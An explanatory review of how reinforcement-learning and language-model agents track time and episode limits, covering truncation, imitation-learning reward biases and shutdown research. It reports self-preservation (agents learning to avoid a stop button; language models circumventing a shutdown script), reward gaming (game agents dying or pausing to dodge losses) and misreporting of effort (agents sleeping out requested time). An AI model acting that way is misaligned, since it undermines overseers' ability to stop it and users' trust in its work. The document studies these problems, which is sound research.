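The trained agent did not need the video to keep time. It scored 5.00 on a blank video and still scored 4.35 on a video of random frames. But agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random videos failed to learn the task, so the changing pictures seem to have helped the agent develop its rhythm.

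A rhythm is much less useful than a count for tracking an episode. A pure four-step oscillation is in the same phase at frames 4, 8 and 12, so it can indicate when to mark the next frame but not how many of the 20 frames are left. To track the remaining frames, the network would need a slower oscillation, a ramp or a combination of rhythms that doesn't repeat within the episode.

State-space models, a family of recurrent networks with a simple linear memory, can provide such a combination before any training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained agents to pick the longest of three stimuli. With no input, each unit in the memory they used follows

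$$h_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,h_i(t)$$

where $h_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane. If $\lambda_i$ has a magnitude of 1, the unit's state moves around a circle at a constant speed, and its horizontal position is the activity that the researchers plot. Over a 30-step delay, a unit that starts at the far right and completes half a turn looks like a ramping cell, because its activity falls steadily. A unit that starts at the far left and completes a full turn looks like a time cell, because its activity peaks halfway through.

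Lu and colleagues set the initial speeds with HiPPO, a method for compressing an input's history into a limited memory. The network had an orderly sequence of time cells before training, which changed the values of $\lambda_i$ by only about 9% on average. The agents chose the longest stimulus 88% of the time.

Networks that started with random values did about as well, but their units never formed an orderly sequence. On average, the units' peaks fell in only about 2.5 of the 30 time slots in a delay, so an agent can evidently judge durations without time cells. The sequence did help when the researchers trained only the output layer. The HiPPO networks then reached 50% accuracy and the random ones 34%, about the same as guessing among three options. After training with 30-step delays, only the HiPPO networks could recover on much longer delays by retraining the output layer.

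Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, gave agents a memory designed to adjust to longer durations. Its units peak at times spaced by a constant ratio, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps after an event. With this spacing, doubling every duration in the task shifts the same pattern of activity along by one unit. Agents with this memory learned timing tasks over a wide range of durations, while agents with an LSTM learned less reliably when the timescale changed.

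### Decodable time and used time

These studies support three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Time is decodable if a researcher can predict the elapsed time from the network's activity, usually with a simple statistical model called a probe.
- The agent's behaviour depends on time if its actions or value estimates change when the time changes and everything else stays the same.
- A unit causes this dependence if changing the unit's activity changes the agent's timing in a predictable way.

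In *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) show that elapsed time can be decoded from an agent's activity even when the agent misjudges durations. They trained four agents to compare two durations and could decode the time since a stimulus began from the LSTM's activity with 99.56% accuracy. A probe fitted only to trials the agent answered correctly was about as accurate on trials the agent got wrong. They could also decode elapsed time during the delay between the two stimuli, when the agent had no reason to measure it.

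Huang and colleagues conclude that the network's tracking of time is separate from its judgement of duration. Their evidence shows that decodable time is not enough for a correct answer, but the agent may still use that time when it answers. It also has to remember the first duration through the delay and compare it with the second, and its mistakes could arise in either of those steps.

Intervening on the units gives more direct evidence about causes. Lin and colleagues set the activity of selected units to zero throughout a trial, and the agents' performance fell by the same amount whether the units were time cells, ramping cells or chosen at random. Because the units are all connected, this also disturbs the units that were not selected, so the researchers tried a second version in which they replayed activity from a normal trial and zeroed only the selected units. They had to zero many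 more units this way before performance dropped. They infer that time cells and ramping cells contribute mostly by sustaining the activity of the network as a whole. However, the random selections could also include time cells and ramping cells, which makes the comparison less informative if those cells make up much of the network.

Removing a unit can show whether the agent needs it but not what the unit contributes. Changing the time that the network represents would be more informative. In Deverett's recurrent agent, for instance, a researcher could raise the activity halfway through the gap by as much as it normally climbs in 20 frames. If the activity controls the wait, the agent should wait about 20 frames too long. Deverett and colleagues recorded the activity but did not alter it. The 2025 study of the video-watching agent also shows only a correlation between the agent's oscillations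 and its actions.

Researchers can test whether behaviour depends on time by changing the elapsed time without changing the network. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) does this with robots that learned by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. In the demonstrations the robot repeats an action at a steady pace, so elapsed time is a good guide to progress. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy on a picking task and 80% on a swinging task, roughly twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. After an idle interval, the robots overestimated their progress. The demonstrations contained hardly any idle periods, so training did not discourage the robots from relying on elapsed time.

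### From an interval to the end of the episode

The interval-timing tasks above don't require the agent to track the episode's limit, which was 300 seconds or 50 trials in Deverett's experiment and 200 steps in Chronocooked.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies agents in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks, with episodes of at most 32 steps. The agents receive no clock, and success at step $t$ earns a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/32$, which falls from 0.775 at step 8 to 0.325 at step 24. A probe could predict the step number from the LSTM's memory with an average $R^2$ of 0.84 over 20 training runs (1 would be perfect, and 0 no better than always guessing the average). The researchers tested the probe on maps they had not used to fit it. The agent's current observation was of no use for predicting the step.

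The study also tested whether the agent benefits from this information. Erasing the LSTM's memory at every step reduced the agent's score by 28 percentage points, to 67.0%. Giving this agent a clock raised its score to 91.5%, so the memory seems to help on this task mainly by supplying the time. The researchers suggest that without the time, the value function has to average over early and late situations that look identical, which is also the explanation Pardo and colleagues gave for agents without a clock.

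This is good evidence that the agent benefits from tracking elapsed time, but it does not show whether the agent anticipates the end of the episode. The reward falls with every step, so the step number would be useful even without a limit. The probe cannot distinguish elapsed time from remaining time either. With a fixed limit, the remaining time is always 32 minus the elapsed time, so a linear probe predicts both equally well.

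A researcher could tell whether an agent counts steps by changing the time limit without notice and observing the agent's value estimates and actions. Suppose an agent with a memory but no clock controls the motionless hopper, which earns 1 per step, and every training episode ends after 1,000 steps with no further reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that doesn't count will estimate the value at about 91 on every step. An agent that counts will estimate about 100 for most of the episode, 63 with a hundred steps left and 1 on the last step.

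After training, the researcher lets the episode run for 1,500 steps. If the agent's estimate of future reward falls towards 1 as step 1,000 approaches, even though the rewards will continue, the agent has learned when the episode usually ends. The same test works for actions. A hopper that has learned to throw itself forward at the end of an episode should do so shortly before step 1,000.

Shortening the episode to 500 steps is a different test. The counting agent has no information about the new limit, so it should still estimate a value of about 99 at step 490. If it lowered its estimate before the episode ended, it would have to be using a cue that the researcher had overlooked.

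The longer run does not show where the agent keeps its count. To find out, the researcher could wait until step 900 and replace the contents of the agent's memory with those from step 100, leaving the hopper's posture and speed unchanged. If the estimate jumps from about 63 back to 100, the count is in the memory. If it stays at about 63, the agent is inferring the time from its observations. An agent that can observe the distance it has covered might do this. The researcher could check by slowing the hopper down and seeing whether it leaps at the usual step or at the usual distance.

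The experiment also needs a comparison agent with the same network and 1,000-step episodes, but trained to bootstrap at the limit. Its training gives it no reason to anticipate step 1,000, so its value estimates should stay level as that step approaches. A probe might well decode the step number from its memory anyway, since even untrained recurrent networks change in regular ways over time.

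## Agents that can bring the end closer or put it off

In most of the experiments described so far, the time limit arrives at the same step whatever the agent does. But many agents can affect when an episode ends. A hopper can fall over, an agent in a maze can find the exit, and a program playing a video game can press pause. Whether an agent hurries towards the end or puts it off depends largely on the rewards it expects from continuing, because the usual update counts all rewards after a termination as zero.

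### The sign of the reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and can enter a pit that ends the episode. Its discounted return is −100 if it carries on forever and −1 if it enters the pit immediately, so it heads for the pit. If the reward is +1 instead, the returns are 100 and 1, so it avoids the pit.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can end the episode, a policy that does so after $k$ steps gains only $c\,(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant can change which policy is best. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a run of ten steps gains 9.6 and an endless run gains 100. Designers often use this effect on purpose. Hopper gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, which encourages it not to fall. A small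 penalty per step encourages an agent in a maze to finish quickly.

The penalty can backfire if there is a quicker way to end the episode. Suppose a goal is 30 steps away, every step costs 1, and the pit is one step away. If the goal is worth 50, walking to it is worth about 11, which is far better than jumping into the pit. If the goal is worth 20, the walk is worth about −11 and the pit is better. The goal has to be worth about 34 before walking to it is the better choice.

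Two well-known older cases come from video games. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner got itself killed at the end of the first level, which kept it out of the second, where it tended to lose. In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by searching ahead for button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory, such as the score. It played Tetris badly, and just before it lost, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy's program was not a reinforcement learning agent, since it searched and did not learn from rewards, but it also had nothing to gain from letting the game end.

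### Survival bias and termination bias

An agent can acquire the same kind of preference without a hand-written reward. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert and not the agent, and the agent's reward rises with $D$. The reward is commonly either $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, or $\log D$, which is always negative. When the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the agent gets 0.69 or −0.69 per step.

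Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that popular algorithms of this kind, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), give zero reward after the end of an episode. The positive formula then gives the agent an incentive to stay in the episode, and the negative one gives it an incentive to leave, whatever the expert did. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

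Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never goes from 2 back to 1, so that step earns almost no reward. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so a well-trained discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so the discriminator gives it $D = 2/3$.

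With the positive formula, those two steps earn 0.69 and 1.10. The loop is worth 2.44 in total and the expert's route 1.78, so the agent does better by looping than by copying the expert. The expert's route would be worth more only if the step from 1 to 2 earned less than about 2% of what the step to the goal earns, and it earns 63%.

Jena and colleagues show how general the problem is. They assume an ideal discriminator that pays $R$ for every expert action and nothing for any other. One step before the goal, finishing earns $R$. Alternating forever between a wrong step and a right one earns

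$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

Looping is worth about $50R$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, and it yields a higher return than finishing whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. Nearly every agent trained on long episodes has a discount factor in that range.

The negative formula can make an algorithm look better than it is. Jena and colleagues trained agents in small grid tasks, some of which end only when the agent reaches a goal. In these simpler tasks, agents learned to reach the goal even when the researchers fixed $D$ at 0.5, so that the recordings had no influence. Every step gave a reward of −0.69, so agents did better by reaching the goal sooner.

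### The EarlyTerm tasks

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until the time limit or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert stays as long as it can, and −1 in EarlyTerm-, so the expert ends the episode at once. An algorithm that copies the expert in both cases passes both tasks, while one with a survival bias passes only EarlyTerm+ and one with a termination bias passes only EarlyTerm-.

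The researchers tested three implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm-. The third did the reverse. All three were supposed to be the same algorithm, so the difference came from their implementations. On a task such as Hopper, where staying upright earns much of the reward, the first two could easily be mistaken for better imitators.

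### Giving the end a reward of its own

Textbooks often describe the end of an episode as an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues kept the absorbing state but let the discriminator learn its reward, $r_a$. If the last real step earns $r_T$, the return from that step is then

$$r_T + \gamma r_a + \gamma^2 r_a + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_a$$

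The change to the program is small. The observation gets one extra number, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other numbers are 0 in the absorbing state. If the expert reaches a goal, its recordings now include the absorbing state, and the discriminator rewards the agent for getting there too. If the expert is a hopper that never falls, its recordings don't include the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn that only the agent falls, and the positive formula gives almost no reward for it from then on. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable with the closed formula on the right than when the agent learned the value of the absorbing state by bootstrapping.

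The repair still requires data on why each episode ended. If an expert hopper's recording stops at step 1,000 because of a time limit and the program adds an absorbing state there, the discriminator will learn to treat ending an episode as expert behavior and will reward the agent for falling.

Jena and colleagues raised three objections to the repair. First, it requires access to the environment's code, or at least a wrapper around it, which a designer may not have. Second, it may need more practice, because the agent has one more state to match. Third, Kostrikov and colleagues had compared their method, which reuses stored experience, with methods that don't. When Jena and colleagues wrote a version without stored experience, it learned more slowly than GAIL.

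Their most serious objection is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. One of their tasks has four doors of different colours. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. If $D$ is 0.5 in the absorbing state, the positive formula makes that state worth about 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The ten or so steps on the way to the door are worth under 7 in total, so opening the wrong door reduces the agent's return very little. The repaired algorithm settled on poor policies in tasks with several endings, as did GAIL with the negative formula. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the algorithm and ran three random seeds per task.

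They proposed a third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Looping no longer increases the agent's total reward, because each wrong step cancels the gain from a right one, and leaving early gives up the positive rewards still to come. The new formula clearly did better than the others on the tasks with several endings.

However, it did badly on simulated robots. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, ran GAIL with eight reward formulas on six continuous control tasks. The table gives three of them, with scores normalised so that 1 is roughly the expert's level.

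| Reward formula | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Always negative | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Either sign | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The pattern in the table fits Kostrikov and colleagues' explanation well, although Wang says the success of the positive formula conflicts with their results. The choice of formula hardly matters in HalfCheetah and Reacher, the only two of the six tasks in which nothing the robot does can end the episode. In the other four, a fall ends the episode, so a bias towards survival is what the task requires.

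Kostrikov and colleagues had also predicted that the reward formula that can take either sign would fail. At the start of training, the discriminator easily detects the agent's clumsy actions, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode before it has learned to walk. Jena and colleagues' argument that ending an episode early never benefits the agent assumes an agent that can already perform the expert's actions. Wang did not test the absorbing-state repair, so these results show only that a reward with both signs cannot replace it. A positive reward is not enough either. One formula that always gave a reward of at least 1 failed on Ant and did poorly on Hopper and Walker2d, perhaps, as Wang suggests, because it gave high rewards even for actions that looked nothing like the expert's.

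### When a person stops the run

Sometimes a person ends an episode to stop a robot from doing something wrong. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a simulated expert watches the agent and can trigger an emergency stop. The agent receives a reward of −1 when it is stopped and 0 otherwise. The aim is to improve a starting policy that already does the task to some extent.

An agent can learn to avoid being stopped without learning to do the task. In one experiment on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the expert stopped any craft that descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only from the stops stayed away from the ground altogether. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for staying close to its starting policy, it learned to land.

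They then removed the penalty for being stopped. With no new reward, training should have left the starting policy unchanged. But when the program recorded each stop as a termination, the agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the fact that ending the episode cuts off everything else the agent could have gained, including the reward for staying close to its starting policy, and this loss outweighs everything else.

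Recording the stop as a truncation removes the loss. Write $e$ for the penalty, which is 1 if the expert stops the agent and 0 otherwise. The target for the value estimate changes from $-e$ to

$$-e + \gamma V(s')$$

If the next state is worth 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target for an unstopped step is 49.5. Recording a stop with a penalty of 1 as a termination lowers the target by 50.5, to −1. Recording it as a truncation lowers the target by only the intended penalty, to 48.5. With a penalty of zero, a truncated stop leaves the target unchanged.

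With terminations, an agent also loses more when it is stopped in a higher-value state, so the agents with the most to gain from carrying on have the strongest reason to avoid the person with the stop button. The evidence comes from a simulated expert in one environment. Real supervisors react late, and the researchers tested delays in a separate experiment. When the stop came 32 steps late, the success rate of the agent that learned only from stops fell from 62% to 1%, while the agent that also stayed close to its starting policy still succeeded 99% of the time.

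### The shutdown problem

Bootstrapping through a stop works while an algorithm is computing the agent's targets, but it does not determine what a capable agent will do after training if it understands that somebody might switch it off. This is the shutdown problem, and Elliott Thornley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a proof about it that resembles the example of the pit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the proof and its assumptions, including that the agent plans by backward induction. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

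Researchers have proposed several other solutions to the shutdown problem. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, review them and find a weakness in each:

- Utility indifference adds a correction to the agent's goals so that being shut down is always worth as much as carrying on. The agent then acts as though shutdown were impossible and has no reason to keep the button working.
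- A shutdown timer gives the agent goals that run out after a set period, so that it then prefers to stop. There may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.
- An agent whose goal is to be shut down does useful work as a means to that end. It might instead behave badly on purpose so that people switch it off, which is termination bias built in by design.
- Safe interruptibility relies on learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, that do not learn to avoid interruptions. In a 2017 test in a gridworld, an agent based on Q-learning allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist it.

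The truncated update in the intervention study works much like utility indifference, because the term $\gamma V(s')$ makes up for the future reward the agent loses when it is stopped. It probably has the same weakness, since an agent trained this way has no reason to avoid being stopped but also no reason to help anyone stop it.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes that the agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Among runs that end after ten steps, for example, the agent prefers collecting more to collecting less. It has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of twenty, however much better one of them looks.

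Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. Suppose an agent prefers two coins in a short run to one coin in a short run, but chooses at random between either of these and three coins in a long run. No single scale of value could produce this pattern, because two short runs that both tie with the same long run would have to tie with each other. POST therefore conflicts with the assumption, common to the proofs about the shutdown problem, that the agent can rank all outcomes.

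The training scheme is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same short task many times in a row, without being able to see or remember what it did on earlier attempts. On attempt $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of long runs, because collecting everything available earns 1 at any length. The other factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often.

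With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two possible run lengths, a perfect first run earns 1. If that run was long, another long run earns 0.95 and a short one 1.05. The agent cannot remember which length it chose, so its best policy is to pick each half the time, which earns 2.001 on average over two runs, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the long run. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward always chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

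The lack of memory is essential, because an agent that could tell its second attempt from its first would alternate between short and long runs and earn 2.054. It would choose each length deliberately, and its training would not have taught it to choose at random.

### What the gridworld agents learned

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays the end. In one grid, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long run. An ordinary agent that hardly discounts future reward would always press the button. The researchers wanted an agent that presses it half the time and takes the best coin available in either case.

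They measure the second of these aims by usefulness, the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the chosen length. They measure the first by neutrality, which for probabilities $P(l)$ of choosing length $l$ is

$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

With two possible episode lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The first agents used tables of values and trained on one grid at a time. They learned to be useful and neutral, and needed only slightly more training than ordinary agents to collect coins effectively.

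Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training neural networks on 976 grids and testing them on 200 others with layouts not seen in training. The agents' observations include the number of steps left until shutdown. The table gives the scores from the paper's April 2026 version.

| Training algorithm | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
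| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If an agent behaved the same way in every grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean that it chose one episode length 79% of the time. The PPO and A2C agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness, respectively, than agents trained with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

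The language-model test was much simpler. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the models named in the forum summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, read a description of a grid with two coins and a button that gives them more time, then picked one of five written options, such as pressing the button and taking the larger coin. They only stated an intention and never moved through a grid or lost any time, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how they would behave as agents whose runs could really end.

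### Objections to neutral agents

An agent trained to choose run lengths at random might also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside a gridworld, no action guarantees a run of a particular length. POST, together with other conditions that they expect advanced agents to meet, implies that an agent will never give up anything it values to make one length more likely than another. Cullen and colleagues state a version of this as a rule for choosing between two options that leave the same run lengths possible. The agent compares the options by adding up the value it expects in a run of each length, ignoring how likely each length is.

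Suppose an agent expects to collect 2 coins if its run is short and 10 if it is long, and both are equally likely. Blocking the shutdown button would give it one coin fewer in either case but raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An agent that maximises its expected coins blocks the button, because that raises its average from 6 to 8.2. A neutral agent compares the unweighted totals, $2 + 10$ and $1 + 9$, and leaves the button alone. This is a proof about an idealised agent. Experiments have tested only choices between fixed lengths, so nobody has yet shown that an agent trained with DReST follows this rule when the outcomes are uncertain.

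Thornley and colleagues reject training the agent never to press the delay button, though this might seem safer. They argue that it would give the agent a preference for short runs, and that an advanced agent with that preference might accept losses, or misbehave, to be shut down sooner.

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three, which lets the agent collect two coins. An ordinary agent usually presses the button, while a neutral one does so half the time. Both score a perfect 1 for usefulness, because the measure counts only the coins available in a run of the length the agent chose. If the long run offered 100 coins and the short run 1, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average. It would still choose the long run only half the time if that run offered a million coins.

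Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but say that an agent trained to maximise them would violate POST and might resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues describe the drawback of their method as small, but they mean the extra practice it requires, not the drawback Thorstad describes. The loss in the gridworld also comes from choosing at random between fixed lengths. In an uncertain world, the rule above leads the agent to do good work for every length its run might have, and it loses out only when a longer run would have been worth what it took to get.

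Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that Thornley's proof describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want would take it into account. Thornley and colleagues argue that designs relying on this kind of deference seem to need an agent that already has the right goals. Neutrality is meant for agents whose goals have turned out wrong.

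The experiments Thorstad reviews can also be read both ways. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the prompt explained how to comply. The models may therefore have been confused about which instruction took priority, and were perhaps trying to finish their task. All of these models date from 2025, and none had been trained to be neutral about when its run ended.

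## Language-model agents under time and token budgets

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, so the questions about tracking time and handling cut-offs apply to these models too. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and one special token marks the end of the response. The model can write this token at any step to end its run, while a gridworld agent has to reach a button to change the length of its run.

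### An episode that ends with a stop token

In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the standard reinforcement learning terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and adding that token to the text gives the next state. An episode is one response, which ends when the model emits the stop token or the text reaches a maximum length. The reward usually comes only at the end of the episode, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

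The hopper's episode also ends early if it falls, but a language model can end its response at any step by choosing a stop token, without penalty. Yang and colleagues point out that the length of an episode therefore depends on the policy, so training can change it. If responses that check their own work earn more reward, the model learns to write longer responses, and more of them will reach the maximum length. Similarly, the simulated robots reached their time limits more often as they improved.

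Few training schemes use anything like partial-episode bootstrapping when a response reaches the maximum length. According to the survey, most have no value function and use only the final reward. A response that is cut off mid-argument has no final answer to check, so it normally gets no reward, like a wrong answer. This is defensible if the user would also receive only the unfinished text, since the limit is then part of the task.

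Nearly all of these schemes set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so when the only reward comes at the end, a correct answer earns the same return after 100 tokens as after 10,000. If $\gamma$ were 0.999, a final reward of 1 would have a discounted value of 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response and 0.007 at the start of a 5,000-token one, which would strongly favour brevity. Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a simple, little-explored way to control length.

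Designers usually control response length through the reward instead. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a token limit, even if the answer is correct, and lowers the limit from one round of training to the next. DAPO, a widely used training recipe, penalizes responses that pass a threshold, and the penalty grows with the overrun. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt, much as upside-down reinforcement learning puts a horizon in the command.

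Under a hard cut-off, a model has to choose between answering now and checking its answer first. Suppose its current answer has a 70% chance of being right, checking would raise that to 90%, and an answer that misses the cut-off earns nothing. If the check has a 10% chance of running past the cut-off, checking gives a $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ chance of success, so the model should check. If that risk is 30%, checking gives only a 0.63 chance, and the model should answer immediately. To choose well, the model needs a count of the tokens it has left and an estimate of how many the check will use.

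Unlike a hopper agent that doesn't observe the time, a language model has a state that includes its whole response so far. No two moments in an episode look identical, and the model could in principle work out how many tokens it has used. It may still lack the token limit, unless the prompt gives it or training always used the same one. Minutes are harder to track because generation speed depends on the hardware and agents also call tools, such as a web search or a program the model has written. A tool call can take a second or an hour and add the same few lines to the text.

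### Telling the time from text

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models connect the amount of text with the time it takes to produce. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no other information, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time.

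The researchers then added both replies' token counts and logs showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The two small models mostly kept choosing the longer text and were right only 13% and 16% of the time. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning answered in line with the logs and scored 94% and 99%. The results show that models associate longer replies with longer writing times. They are weaker evidence that a model can track how long its own work has taken, because the replies came from other conversations.

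*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents can work for a requested length of time, forecast how long they will take on a task, and estimate afterwards how long they took. Its 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to programming and automated research. The main experiments compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, programs that let a model run commands and edit files, and the agents could check a clock through them.

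For 23 finished tasks, the researchers asked each agent how long it had needed. With the session intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, or about 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other explicit time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. Astra's error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6.

So the agents mostly read the time from the transcript, and many searched it for clock readings. The size of the drop is less certain, because the stripped transcripts also lacked the models' hidden reasoning. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, which leave little text to judge the time by. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Even these smaller errors would matter under a deadline. An agent that has an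 hour and underestimates elapsed time by a factor of 1.7 would estimate that 25 minutes remain when its time is up.

### Working for a requested time

For the main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each prompt to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. The requested times ranged from a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, typically with requested times a factor of four apart (1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, for example). Nothing happened when the requested time was up, so the agent decided when to stop, unless it reached a hidden cut-off at twice the longest time requested for that task. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent can time the end of its own episode.

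The table gives the results, with the agents' typical forecast errors in the last row. A run counts as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The errors are factors, so 1 would be perfect and 2 means the agent's forecast was typically double or half the actual value.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Runs that ended early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
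| Runs that ended late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical error against the request | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical error of forecasts | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It overran the shortest request for a task 79% of the time and stopped early on the longest 89% of the time. It adjusted more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a subset of the tasks. Switching harnesses changed each model's behaviour by far less than the two models differed from each other, so the harness does not explain Fable's results.

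Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, and the researchers compared the forecast with the length of a separate run that had no requested duration. All three agents mostly guessed too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Fable made the best forecasts but was by far the worst at keeping to a requested duration, so its difficulty is unlikely to come from a poor sense of how long work takes.

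An agent can also end on time without having worked for the whole period. Of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that required tools, 11 were still making progress near the end, 24 were re-checking earlier work, and 14 had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Those 14 were the only runs that slept among the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, or 9%. When asked to work for 75 seconds on one science question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

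Waiting is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that has finished answering a closed question has nothing useful to do with another 19 minutes. On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, agents scored exactly the same on the longest request as on the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times longer. But a user who paid for an hour of work would presumably want to know that the agent spent half of it waiting.

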